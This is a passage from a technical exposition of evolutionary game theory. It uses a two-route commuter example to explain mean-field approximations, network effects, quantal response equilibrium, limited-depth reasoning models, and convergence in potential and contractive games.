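which gives a standard deviation of about 0.26/√N. That is 0.026 for 100 drivers and 0.0026 for 10,000. The travel time on route A therefore typically varies by about 16 seconds in the smaller town and less than 2 seconds in the larger one.

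If each driver chose A with probability 0.71 regardless of traffic, the standard deviation of x would be 0.45/√N. It is actually lower because an extra driver on A makes the others slightly more likely to choose B. The correlation between any two drivers is only about −0.67/N, or −0.007 in a town of 100, so the mean dynamic can omit it. But the number of pairs grows with N², and together these correlations cut the variance of x by two-thirds.

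A similar calculation works along the whole path of the mean dynamic. *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (2017) describes this as the central limit or linear noise approximation, in which the state is the deterministic path plus a normally distributed term of size 1/√N.

### Why the theorem needs a fixed period

The approximation theorem holds over a fixed, finite period as the population grows, and it does not extend to an infinite period. Under logit choice, every switch always has some chance of happening, so a finite population eventually visits every state, as Sandholm notes in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. All 100 commuters will therefore be on route B at once at some point, but that state is 27 standard deviations from the rest point, so nobody should expect to see it.

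Such excursions matter more when there are several stable rest points. In the coordination game with low noise, the mean dynamic stays near whichever pure equilibrium it approaches, while a finite population occasionally crosses to the other. Benaïm and Weibull show that the time before a population leaves the area around a stable state grows exponentially with N. The later section on rare mistakes covers where the population spends most of its time in the very long run. Park and colleagues point out that if a single set of states attracts the mean dynamic from every starting point, a large population spends almost all its time near that set.

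Imitation can also fail because of chance. Suppose drivers sometimes copy a random driver, even when they are on the quicker route, and the probability that they do so rises linearly with the length of their own trip. This rule leads to the replicator equation, and the mean dynamic takes the drivers to x = 0.8. But in a finite town, chance will eventually put everyone on the same route, and imitators never leave it. Benaïm and Weibull prove that this happens with probability one for any finite N, although it may take so long that it has little practical relevance.

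Unstable rest points are a more practical concern. Under the mean dynamic, a population that starts exactly at one stays there forever, but with N agents, random switching soon produces a deviation of about 1/√N. If deviations double every unit of time, 10,000 agents start with a deviation of about 0.01, which becomes large after six or seven units. With a million agents, the deviation starts at about 0.001 and takes about ten units, so having a hundred times as many agents delays the departure by only about three units.

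### When agents know only some of the others

So far, every agent has responded to the whole population. In *Mean-Field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogenous Interactions*, Sridhar and Kar (2021) studied agents who respond to a weighted average of their contacts' strategies. A matrix W lists the weights, and each agent's weights add up to one.

Sridhar and Kar first examined the ordinary mean dynamic, which ignores the network. Apart from random fluctuations, its error over a fixed period is at most a constant times a number λ. To define λ, suppose each agent has a number, the numbers add up to zero, and each is replaced by the weighted average of the numbers of that agent's contacts. λ is the largest fraction of the pattern's overall size that can survive this averaging. If everyone is in contact with everyone, nothing survives and λ is zero. If two districts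 have few contacts between them, a pattern with positive numbers in one and negative numbers in the other survives almost entirely. When all agents have equally many contacts, a small λ corresponds to a large spectral gap, which is the difference between the largest eigenvalue of the contact weight matrix W and the absolute value of the next.

The network-aware version has a separate equation for each agent's probability of using each strategy. With two strategies and 1,000 agents, it has 1,000 linked equations instead of one. This version is accurate if the Frobenius norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is small compared with √N, and if no agent has far more influence than the rest. The ratio of the norm to √N, which Sridhar and Kar call θ, is 1/√d when everyone has d equally weighted contacts. Accuracy therefore depends on how many contacts agents have, regardless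 of how those contacts are arranged.

The table gives approximate values for about 1,000 agents.

| Network | Contacts per agent | λ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in contact | all | 0 | 0.03 |
| Random | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ring, nearest neighbours | 500 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Ring, nearest neighbours | 100 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Random | 4 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the ring with 100 contacts, only the network-aware version has a useful guarantee. Sridhar and Kar simulated the coordination game on such rings, using logit choice with a noise level of 0.1. At the start, 80% of the 1,000 agents used strategy 1. When the other 20% formed a single block, the network-aware equations followed the simulation closely, but the ordinary mean dynamic was badly wrong. In the ordinary version, every agent sees 20% of others using strategy 2, less than the one-third needed to make it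 the better choice. But an agent at the edge of the block sees about half of its 100 contacts using strategy 2, so the strategy can spread outwards.

When Sridhar and Kar instead placed the users of strategy 2 at random, the ordinary mean dynamic was accurate on every ring they tried, even though λ was not small. Random placement made each agent's neighbourhood a fair sample of the population. Surprisingly, the approximation also stayed accurate over longer periods. So errors can be large when λ is large, but they don't have to be, and the starting arrangement can matter as much as the network.

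### Lattices and sparse networks

With only four contacts per agent, θ is 0.5 however large the population is, so neither version has a useful guarantee. One reason is that four neighbours are a poor sample of the population. Suppose 30% of agents on a square lattice, placed at random, use strategy 2 in the coordination game. Strategy 1 is the best response to the population average, so every revising agent chooses it in the mean dynamic. But an agent who responds to her four neighbours does better with strategy 2 if at least two of them use it, which happens with a probability of about 35%. Since about 35% of revising agents choose strategy 2 and only 30% of the population uses it, its share initially rises.

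The second reason is that each agent always interacts with the same four neighbours, who also respond to her. Neighbours' choices become correlated, patches form, and the shares alone no longer determine what happens next. Adding more agents creates more patches but doesn't weaken the correlation within them.

A pair approximation captures some of this correlation. It tracks the shares and the probability pᵢⱼ that the two ends of a randomly chosen link use strategies i and j. An agent using strategy i then has a neighbour using j with probability pᵢⱼ/xᵢ instead of xⱼ. If 20% of agents use strategy 2 and p₂₂ is 0.18, nine in ten of these agents' neighbours also use it. Agents using strategy 2 then earn 1.8 on average, while the calculation using only the shares gives 0.4.

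The equations for pairs depend on groups of three, because an agent's decision to switch also depends on her other neighbours. To avoid an endless series of equations, pair approximation assumes that two neighbours of the same agent are independent once her own strategy is known. The probability of finding i, j and k in a row is then pᵢⱼpⱼₖ/xⱼ. This works best on random networks, where an agent's neighbours rarely have other connections to each other. It is less accurate on lattices, which have many short loops and where large patches of agents using the same strategy create correlations over distances that pairs can't capture.

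Graphon models are for dense networks, in which the number of contacts grows in proportion to the population. Each agent has a position u between 0 and 1, and a function W(u, v), the graphon, gives the density of contacts between positions u and v. There is a separate population state x(u) at each position, and agents there respond to the local average

∫ W(u, v) x(v) dv / ∫ W(u, v) dv.

For the ring, W is 1 for positions close together and 0 otherwise, so the model can represent how a block of strategy 2 spreads. If W is the same everywhere, the local average equals the population average and the model reduces to the ordinary mean dynamic. Sandholm cites a related 2013 result for spatial games with long-range interactions, where the random process also approaches a deterministic equation for the share at each location.

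The graphon approach doesn't help with the lattice. If each agent keeps four contacts while the population grows, the fraction of possible links that exist falls to zero, and so does the graphon. Such networks require pair approximations, more detailed approximations that track larger groups of agents, or direct simulation.

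## What equilibrium results when agents choose with errors?

When commuters use logit choice with a noise level of 1, about 71% of them settle on route A, compared with 80% in the Nash equilibrium. The gap doesn't close as the town grows, because it comes from the drivers' errors and not from the random fluctuations of a small population. Errors change the traffic and therefore the travel times, which determine how often drivers err. At about 71%, the travel times lead to errors at the rate that keeps the split unchanged.

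McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, named this kind of balance a quantal response equilibrium. They defined it for a game with a fixed set of players, each of whom chooses with errors and expects the others to do the same. For a population, let Cᵢ(π) be the probability that an agent chooses strategy i when the list of payoffs is π. A population state x is a quantal response equilibrium if

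xᵢ = Cᵢ(F(x)) for every strategy i.

When agents choose with errors, the population is in equilibrium if the share of agents playing each strategy equals the probability of choosing that strategy, given the payoffs those shares produce. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, call such a state a perturbed equilibrium. It is a rest point of the mean dynamic ẋ = C(F(x)) − x, where x is the vector of shares, F gives the payoffs, and C gives the choice probabilities. The logit dynamic is a special case. Agents in this version need not know that others make errors, because current payoffs already reflect those errors.

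Every population game has at least one such state. The choice probabilities change continuously with the shares, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem applies.

### The commuters' equilibrium

With two routes, the logit condition becomes

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (8 − 10x)/η.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a driver is on A. The right side is A's time advantage in minutes, divided by the noise level. As x rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the equation has exactly one solution. At η = 1 and x = 0.71, both sides are about 0.9.

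| Noise level η | Share on A | Minutes on A | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (Nash) | 0.80 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 17.6 | 18.7 |

Errors shorten the average trip. A driver who takes B by mistake loses a minute or two but shortens the trip for everyone on A, and no trip takes longer than the 20 minutes of the Nash equilibrium. This benefit depends on the example. Here, purely random choice would put half the drivers on A, which happens to be close to the 40% that minimises average time. In the coordination game, errors only hurt a population that has settled on the better strategy, because they produce mismatched pairs.

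### Two derivations of logit choice

The logit formula looks arbitrary, but two quite different accounts of behaviour lead to it.

One account comes from experiments on perception. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, recall that people who judge which of two lights is brighter seldom go wrong when the difference is large, and do little better than guess when it is tiny. A standard model adds a random shock εⱼ to each true payoff πⱼ and has the agent choose the strategy with the highest total. The result is logit choice if the shocks are independent and follow the extreme value distribution

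P(ε ≤ e) = exp(−exp(−e/η − γ)),

where γ ≈ 0.577 makes the average shock zero.

Alarm clocks give a short proof. Let Uⱼ be the waiting time for a clock that rings once per unit of time on average. Then −η(ln Uⱼ + γ) has exactly the distribution above, so we can use it as the shock. The agent picks the strategy with the largest πⱼ − η ln Uⱼ, which is also the one with the smallest Uⱼ exp(−πⱼ/η). This last quantity is the waiting time for a faster or slower clock, one that rings exp(πⱼ/η) times per unit of time. Picking the highest perceived payoff therefore amounts to picking whichever clock rings first. Each of several independent clocks rings first with probability proportional to its rate, so

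Cᵢ(π) = exp(πᵢ/η) / Σⱼ exp(πⱼ/η).

The shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28η, so a driver typically misjudges each route by a little over a minute when the noise level η is 1 and by about 13 minutes when it is 10.

The other account has no shocks. The agent deliberately chooses a list of probabilities y, and she maximises

Σᵢ yᵢπᵢ − η Σᵢ yᵢ ln yᵢ.

The first sum is her expected payoff. The second term, including its minus sign, is η times the entropy of y, which is zero when she is certain to pick one strategy and largest when all strategies are equally likely. At the maximum, she gains nothing by moving a little probability from one strategy to another, so πᵢ − η ln yᵢ must be the same for every strategy. Therefore yᵢ is proportional to exp(πᵢ/η), which is logit choice again. We can read the entropy term as the effort of control, since precise behaviour takes more effort than sloppy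 behaviour. At the commuters' equilibrium with η = 1, a driver who always took A would save a quarter of a minute per trip on average, but the extra effort would outweigh that saving.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that the two accounts also match for choice rules other than logit. If the distribution of shocks does not depend on the payoffs, allows shocks of every size and makes the choice probabilities vary smoothly, then some cost function leads to the same probabilities. The converse is false, because with four or more strategies the cost −Σ ln yⱼ produces choices that no distribution of shocks can reproduce. They also showed that, among rules under which agents choose each strategy in proportion to a weight that increases with its own payoff, only logit comes from either shocks or costs.

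So choice frequencies alone can't show whether a driver misjudges travel times or avoids the effort of being precise, or even whether she is making errors at all. The shock might be a real part of her payoff that the modeller left out, such as the value of running an errand near route B, in which case her choice is optimal. Quantal response equilibrium can therefore describe either boundedly rational agents or rational agents with private information, depending on how the shocks are interpreted.

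Errors also matter when someone tries to steer a population. *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (Park, Certorio and colleagues, 2024) models a planner who pays people to behave more safely during an epidemic. People judge the payments only roughly, so the lowest level of infection that a given budget can sustain depends on the distribution of their errors.

### Matching the majority

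Errors shift the commuters' equilibrium, but it remains unique. There can be several equilibria when agents want to do what most others do.

Suppose each agent chooses +1 or −1, which might stand for two technical standards, and let m be the average choice. It is 1 if everyone chooses +1, −1 if everyone chooses −1, and 0 at an even split. Choosing +1 pays Jm and choosing −1 pays −Jm, where J is the strength of conformity. Write β for 1/η. Under logit choice, the average choice of revising agents is

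(exp(βJm) − exp(−βJm)) / (exp(βJm) + exp(−βJm)) = tanh(βJm),

so in equilibrium m = tanh(βJm). Weiss's mean-field theory of the magnet leads to the same equation. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, used a model of this kind for social behaviour and found several equilibria once the social influence exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is βJ = 1. An even split (m = 0) always solves the equation, but it is not always stable. If chance moves m from 0 to 0.01, revising agents choose +1 slightly more often, and their average choice is about 0.01 × βJ. If βJ is below 1, this average is less than 0.01, and the population drifts back to an even split, the only equilibrium. At exactly 1 it also drifts back, but extremely slowly. If βJ is above 1, the average exceeds 0.01, and the majority grows until the population nears one of two other equilibria, which have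 opposite signs. At βJ = 1.5 these lie near ±0.86, where about 93% of agents make the same choice. Two populations with identical agents and incentives can therefore settle on opposite choices.

The exact threshold depends on everyone responding to the whole population. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) compares this global interaction with local interaction, in which each agent interacts directly with only a few neighbours, though chains of neighbours connect everyone. Physicists' exact results for magnets show that if each agent responds to the average of four neighbours on a square lattice, a lasting majority requires βJ above about 1.76. For agents in a line, as for the chain of atoms in the previous section, no value of βJ is high enough.

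### Smooth choices, abrupt change

Each agent's choice probability varies smoothly with her payoffs, but feedback among agents can make the population respond sharply to small changes. Near an even split, suppose a small change in tastes would raise m by 0.01 if nobody reacted to anyone else. That rise makes +1 more attractive, which raises m by another 0.01 × βJ, then by 0.01 × (βJ)², and so on. The total is 0.01/(1 − βJ), or 0.02 when βJ is 0.5 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. This total grows without limit as βJ approaches 1.

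Above the threshold, a small change in incentives can move a population to a very different equilibrium. If +1 earns an additional payoff of h and −1 an additional payoff of −h, the equation becomes m = tanh(βh + βJm). Suppose βJ is 1.5 and a large majority starts on −1. As h rises from zero, the share choosing +1 increases from 7% to 21%, which it reaches when βh is about 0.21. Beyond that point, no equilibrium with a majority on −1 exists, and the population moves to one where 96% choose +1. If everyone else's choices stayed the same, raising βh from 0.20 to 0.21 would make an individual only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to choose +1. The new majority remains after the incentive is removed and lasts until βh falls below about −0.21. The shift is abrupt relative to the change in incentive, but it still takes time because agents revise their choices one by one.

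A change in the noise level can have the same effect. Suppose nearly everyone in the coordination game uses strategy 1, the worse one. As η rises towards 0.32, the share using strategy 2 grows to about 12%. Above 0.32 the equilibrium near strategy 1 disappears, and the population moves to one where more than 99% use strategy 2. The population keeps using strategy 2 if the noise later falls.

McKelvey and Palfrey used a similar path to choose among Nash equilibria. At very high noise levels, the logit equilibrium is close to uniform choice. In almost all games, following this equilibrium as the noise gradually falls to zero leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game, the path starts near an even split, where strategy 2 has twice the payoff of strategy 1, and ends with everyone on strategy 2. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* determines where this path leads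 in coordination games with two players and two strategies. However, the selected equilibrium is a convincing forecast for a real population only if behaviour started out nearly random. A population that starts with nearly everyone on strategy 1 and little noise stays there for a long time.

The possibility of jumps also matters for applied work. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019), in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, study policies such as subsidies for health products that also affect people they don't target. In computer science, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replace Nash equilibrium with a risk-averse form of quantal response equilibrium when several programs learn together. They do so because a tiny error in estimated payoffs can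 make the Nash equilibrium jump, while their equilibrium changes smoothly. In the majority game, quantal response without risk aversion would prevent such jumps only when βJ is below 1.

### Can any data refute it?

A model with adjustable errors may fit data too easily. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that quantal response equilibrium can match any observed behaviour in any finite game if the researcher can freely choose the distribution of the shocks and every strategy has some users. This remains true if the shocks must average zero and be independent across strategies, or if they may be dependent but must have the same distribution for every strategy.

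Suppose only 30% of the commuters are on A, although it takes 15 minutes and B takes 20. Shocks that average zero can explain this apparent refutation. Suppose drivers judge A correctly, but the shock to B's payoff is worth +6 minutes with probability 0.7 and −14 with probability 0.3. The +6 shock makes B appear to take 14 minutes, so 70% of drivers choose B and 30% choose A. The same choices can result even when both routes' shocks have the same distribution. Let A's shock be uniform between −10 and 10, and let B's be 6 higher than A's, or 14 lower when adding 6 would take it above 10. The choices don't change because the difference between the two shocks has the same distribution as before.

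Such errors are implausible, and Goeree and colleagues responded by restricting the choice probabilities directly. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every strategy has a positive probability, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, a strategy's probability rises when its own payoff does, and strategies with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. For the commuters, the last condition alone rules out most outcomes. If fewer than half of them used A, it would be the faster route, so the condition would require more than half to use it. If more than 80% used A, it would be the slower route, so the condition would require less than half to use it. Only shares between 50% and 80% remain, and logit choice can produce every one of them at some noise level.

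Goeree and colleagues use the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In their version, one of the two ways of matching pays the first player 9 instead of 1. In the Nash equilibrium, she still chooses each side half the time, because her probabilities have to keep her opponent indifferent. Regular quantal response implies that she chooses the side with the large prize more often, as people do in experiments. Only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice probabilities are consistent with regular quantal response.

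The reply gives the theory content only through its conditions, which reasonable errors can violate. In another of Goeree and colleagues' examples, three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and the agent judges the last two almost perfectly but the first very badly, with an error variance of 10. She picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Drivers could behave this way when one road is new and they know little about it. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour, so the conditions seem a fair working assumption, though they should be checked in each case.

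A good fit in a single game is weak evidence for logit choice, because some noise level will match any share of commuters on A from 50% to 80%, whatever the drivers are doing. With three or more strategies, a single noise level has to match several shares at once, which is harder. The tests that Haile and colleagues prefer compare related games while limiting how much the errors may differ between them. If 71% of commuters use A, the implied noise level is 1. If roadworks then add half a minute to B, logit choice at that noise level predicts 74%, and a clearly different share would count against it. A defender could answer that the noise has changed, which is sometimes plausible. Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. A change in noise is much less plausible when the roadworks add only half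 a minute to a 20-minute trip.

### Shallow reasoning and small samples

Quantal response equilibrium relaxes one of Mailath's two "heroic assumptions", maximisation, but keeps the other, consistency, since agents respond to what the others really do. Models of limited depth of reasoning keep maximisation and relax consistency, since their agents choose the best option given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong.

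In level-k models, which Stahl, Wilson and Nagel developed in the mid-1990s, level-0 agents typically choose at random. Level-1 agents choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 agents the best reply to level 1, and so on. Level-1 commuters expect half the town to take A, so that A takes 17 minutes, and they all choose A. Level-2 commuters expect everyone to take A, so that A takes 22 minutes, and they all choose B. Level-3 commuters expect everyone to take B, and they choose A. Each further step of reasoning reverses the choice, so deeper reasoning never brings commuters closer to the equilibrium here.

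*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) makes the beliefs less extreme. Each agent assumes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so with an average of two steps of reasoning, 14% of commuters are at level 0, and levels 1 and 2 have 27% each. Level-2 commuters now expect 83% of the others to take A, so they choose B. Everyone above level 2 expects between 50% and 70% to take A, and so chooses A. Overall, 66% of the town uses A, the same share as under logit choice with a noise level of 2.

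These models suit the first morning after a road opens better than an established commute. When 66% of drivers take route A, the trip takes 18.6 minutes. Level-2 drivers avoid the route because they expect it to take more than 20 minutes, but they would discover their mistake by trying it once.

*Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) studies agents who learn from limited experience. An agent tries each strategy a fixed number of times against random opponents and adopts the one that did best. In equilibrium, the share of agents who adopt each strategy equals the share already using it. With one trial per strategy, this is the rule under which strategy 2 took over the coordination game in the previous section. If a share y uses strategy 2, a share y + y(1 − y)/2 of revising agents choose it, which exceeds y unless y is 0 or 1. The mixed Nash equilibrium is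 therefore not an equilibrium for these agents. Universal use of strategy 1 is an equilibrium, but a few users of strategy 2 can upset it. With three trials per strategy, that equilibrium becomes stable, because a single match with a user of strategy 2 gives strategy 2 a total of 2, while strategy 1 usually scores 3. The errors come from the random draw of opponents, so a researcher has no separate noise level to adjust but still chooses the number of trials.

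The commuting example needs a variant of this model, because a driver learns the effect of the whole town's traffic from one trip on A. Osborne and Rubinstein (2003) considered agents who observe a few others' choices and treat them as typical. Suppose each driver asks three others which route they took. She takes A unless all three did, so in equilibrium the share x of drivers on A satisfies x = 1 − x³, which gives about 68%.

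The models predict nearly the same traffic for different reasons, so one could hardly distinguish them by counting cars. Their predictions diverge when roadworks add half a minute to the travel time on B.

| Model | Share on A when B takes 20 minutes | When B takes 20.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 80% | 85% |
| Logit, noise level 2 | 66% | 69% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average of two steps | 66% | 75% |
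| Sample of three drivers | 68% | 68% |

Under logit choice, every driver becomes slightly more likely to take A, and the extra congestion offsets part of this increase. In the cognitive hierarchy, whole groups switch. The level-2 drivers now prefer A, and the level-3 drivers foresee this and move to B. The drivers who ask three others do not react, because A still looks better whenever at least one of the three took B.

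## In which games does the population settle at an equilibrium?

Commuters who start evenly split end up at x = 0.8 under every standard rule without noise. But with three or more strategies, positive correlation does not determine the direction of motion, and a population could circle an equilibrium forever. Researchers can almost never solve the mean dynamic explicitly to find out whether it does, so they look for features of the payoffs that rule out endless motion.

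### A quantity that moves only one way

The main tool is a Lyapunov function, a continuous function of the population state that either always rises or always falls along every path, and is constant only where the population is at rest. If it rises, the population can't cycle, because returning to an earlier state would require the function to fall back to its earlier value.

A path can approach only rest points. If it kept returning close to a state where the population still moves, the function would rise by at least a fixed amount on each visit and grow without limit. That is impossible because a continuous function has a largest value on the set of population states. The same argument works for a function that always falls.

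### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function f of the population state supplies the incentives for all the strategies:

Fᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ for every strategy i.

If a small share of agents moves from strategy i to strategy j, f changes by that share times Fⱼ − Fᵢ. Every switch to a better-paid strategy therefore raises the potential. For the commuters,

f(x) = 8x − 5x² − 20.

The slope of the potential, 8 − 10x, is the number of minutes a driver saves by taking A, so the potential peaks at x = 0.8, where the saving is zero.

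The potential is a Lyapunov function for every rule that satisfies positive correlation. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

df/dt = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) ẋᵢ = Σᵢ Fᵢẋᵢ,

and positive correlation makes the last sum positive whenever the shares are moving. If the rule also satisfies Nash stationarity, every path approaches the set of Nash equilibria. Nobody needs to know which rule the agents follow, or even whether they all follow the same one. Jeng and Martins have extended this independence from the rule to some payoffs with memory.

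Logit choice violates positive correlation, but it raises an adjusted potential, f(x) − η Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, where η is the noise level. With η = 1, the commuters' adjusted potential peaks at x = 0.71, which is their quantal response equilibrium.

A smooth game has a potential if adding agents to strategy j affects the payoff of strategy i exactly as much as adding agents to i affects the payoff of j. Congestion games pass this test. In these games a route consists of several links, and the delay on each link depends on the total traffic there. A driver on one route delays drivers on another only where the two routes share a link. On a shared link she adds the same delay whichever of the two routes she is taking, so the effects match. The potential is

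f(x) = −Σ_ℓ ∫₀^{u_ℓ} c_ℓ(z) dz,

where u_ℓ is the traffic on link ℓ and c_ℓ(z) is the delay there when traffic is z. Apart from its sign, this is the function that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten minimised in 1956. If delays rise with traffic, the potential is concave, which means it has no lower peaks where a population could stop.

### The top of the potential and the best outcome

The commuters' average payoff is 8x − 10x² − 20, which peaks at x = 0.4. The potential has 5x² in place of 10x² because it treats drivers as if they joined the road one by one, and includes the delay each finds on arrival but not the delay she adds for those already there. As the commuters move from an even split to the maximum of the potential, their average trip lengthens from 18.5 to 20 minutes.

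Sandholm cites a result by Roughgarden and Tardos that if the delay on every link is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. For the commuters, the ratio is 20/18.4, or about 1.09. It would reach 4/3 if route A took 20x minutes, because everyone would then use A and take 20 minutes, while an even split would average 15.

A toll can close the gap if drivers on A pay the equivalent of 10x minutes, the delay an extra driver causes the others. Drivers then compare 12 + 20x minutes on A with 20 on the other route, and the potential of the new game is the average payoff of the old one. Any rule with positive correlation therefore shortens the average trip until x reaches 0.4. To set the toll, the planner must know the delay curve but not which of these rules drivers follow.

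In the coordination game the potential is ½x₁² + x₂², which is half the average payoff, so the average payoff never falls. The population can still end up at the worse equilibrium. The potential has a peak of ½ where everyone uses strategy 1, a peak of 1 where everyone uses strategy 2, and its lowest point at the mixed equilibrium between them. A population that starts with more than two-thirds of agents on strategy 1 moves to the lower peak and stays there.

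### Contractive games

A potential requires effects between strategies to match exactly, and small changes in payoffs usually destroy the match. Lorries may delay cars more than cars delay lorries, for instance. Contractive games need only an inequality:

(x − y)·(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ 0 for all population states x and y.

Under this inequality, strategies that gain users lose payoff relative to strategies that lose users. For the commuters, let x and y be two possible shares on route A. Between these two states, A's share differs by x − y and B's by −(x − y). A's payoff differs by −10(x − y), while B's stays the same. The left-hand side is therefore −10(x − y)², which is negative unless the two states are the same. A game with this property is strictly contractive. The coordination game doesn't satisfy the inequality, because its strategies become more attractive as they gain users.

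A potential game is contractive exactly when its potential is concave, but many contractive games have no potential. Suppose three roads meet, and traffic on each one delays the next road round the circle but not the previous one. If a full load of traffic adds 10 minutes on its own road and 4 on the next, the game has no potential but is strictly contractive, because traffic delays its own road more than it delays the next. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) lists other examples, including the war of attrition, in which animals wait for a resource and the one that waits longer gets it. Rock-paper-scissors is strictly contractive if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. If the two amounts are equal, the left-hand side of the defining inequality is always zero, and if a loss subtracts more, the game isn't contractive.

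The inequality also restricts the set of equilibria. Let x* be an equilibrium and y any other state. Then (y − x*)·F(x*) ≤ 0 because x* is an equilibrium, and (y − x*)·(F(y) − F(x*)) ≤ 0 because the game is contractive. Adding the two gives

(y − x*)·F(y) ≤ 0 for every state y.

Conversely, any state x* that satisfies this condition is an equilibrium. For each fixed y the condition is linear in x*, so if two states satisfy it, every state on the line between them does too. The equilibria therefore form a convex set. A strictly contractive game has only one equilibrium.

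### Why each family of rules needs its own function

Geometrically, the last inequality means that at every state the payoff vector makes an acute or right angle with the direction towards equilibrium. Under positive correlation, the population moves at an acute angle to the payoff vector. But these two angles can add up to more than a right angle, so the population may still move away from equilibrium.

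Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a rule that satisfies both positive correlation and Nash stationarity, yet leads the population into a cycle from many starting states in standard rock-paper-scissors, a contractive game. Agents follow the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, except that they almost ignore any strategy while the strategy it beats is earning clearly more than average. So no single Lyapunov function works in contractive games for all rules that satisfy positive correlation and Nash stationarity, whereas the potential does in potential games.

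Part of the missing structure must come from the rule. If the rate of switching to a strategy depends only on how all the strategies compare with the average, the rule must also satisfy integrability, which means that the rates are the slopes of a single function of those comparisons. This holds, for example, if the rate for each strategy depends only on that strategy's own advantage. The cycling rule violates integrability because the rate of switching to rock depends on how well scissors is doing. For rules like Smith's, the rate of switching to a strategy must depend on the payoff gain in the same way whichever strategy the agent is leaving. Otherwise, good strategies could lose users faster than bad ones.

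The standard rules either meet these conditions or have a separate argument. In contractive games, each rule has a different function that decreases over time.

| Rule | Quantity that falls | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | maxᵢ Fᵢ − F̄ | Gap between the best and the average payoff |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | ½ Σᵢ ([Fᵢ − F̄]₊)² | Squared advantages over the average |
| Smith | ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ([Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊)² | Squared gains still available from switching |
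| Logit | Highest possible value of payoff plus η times entropy, minus its current value | Remaining gain after counting the effort of control |
| Replicator | Σᵢ xᵢ* ln(xᵢ*/xᵢ) | A measure of distance from the equilibrium x* |

Best response has the simplest proof. Let b be the state in which everyone uses the currently best strategy, so the gap is G = (b − x)·F(x) and the population moves at velocity ẋ = b − x. While b stays the same,

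dG/dt = ẋ·(dF/dt) − ẋ·F = ẋ·(dF/dt) − G.

Contractivity makes the first term zero or negative, so the gap shrinks at a rate of at least G. In the commuter example, if drivers start evenly split, the gap falls from 1.5 minutes to at most 0.2 minutes after two units of time.

*Net gains in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) gives a single formula for such functions. It treats a rule as the best an agent can do given her switching costs and constraints, and measures the payoff gain still available after those costs. Each rule still gets its own function because the costs and constraints differ from rule to rule.

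### What imitation does not guarantee

Under the replicator dynamic, the table's measure of distance from the equilibrium x* changes at the rate (x − x*)·F(x). In a strictly contractive game, this rate is negative whenever x ≠ x*, so the population converges to x* if every strategy used in equilibrium is present at the start.

Without strictness, the rate can be zero everywhere. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the distance never changes, and the population follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. A population that starts near the equilibrium stays near it but never reaches it. The best response, logit, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith dynamics all converge in the same game.

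It is also unclear how far the replicator's success extends to other imitative rules. Sandholm (2015) called their global convergence in contractive games an open question. *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) proves that any rule with finite regret converges in strictly contractive games. A rule has finite regret if its total payoff never falls more than a fixed amount behind that of any single strategy, whatever payoffs arise. The replicator dynamic has this property, but Smith's rule doesn't. When one option always yields 0.5 and the other swings between −1 and 1, agents who follow Smith's rule average about 0.45, less than they would get by staying with the first option. Smith's rule still converges in contractive games, so finite regret isn't necessary for convergence.

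### Evolutionarily stable states

Many games are contractive only near a particular equilibrium. A state x* is evolutionarily stable if

(y − x*)·F(y) < 0 for every other state y close to x*.

The inequality means that if a tiny group using the strategies in proportions x* joins a population at y, the newcomers earn more on average than the residents. Maynard Smith and Price's original condition concerned animals that all play the same mixed strategy. It requires that x* be an equilibrium, and that any invading strategy that does as well against x* as x* does must do worse than x* against the invading strategy. In population games the two versions are equivalent. Since agents choose as individuals and don't care about their group's average payoff, the condition matters here only as a test for stability.

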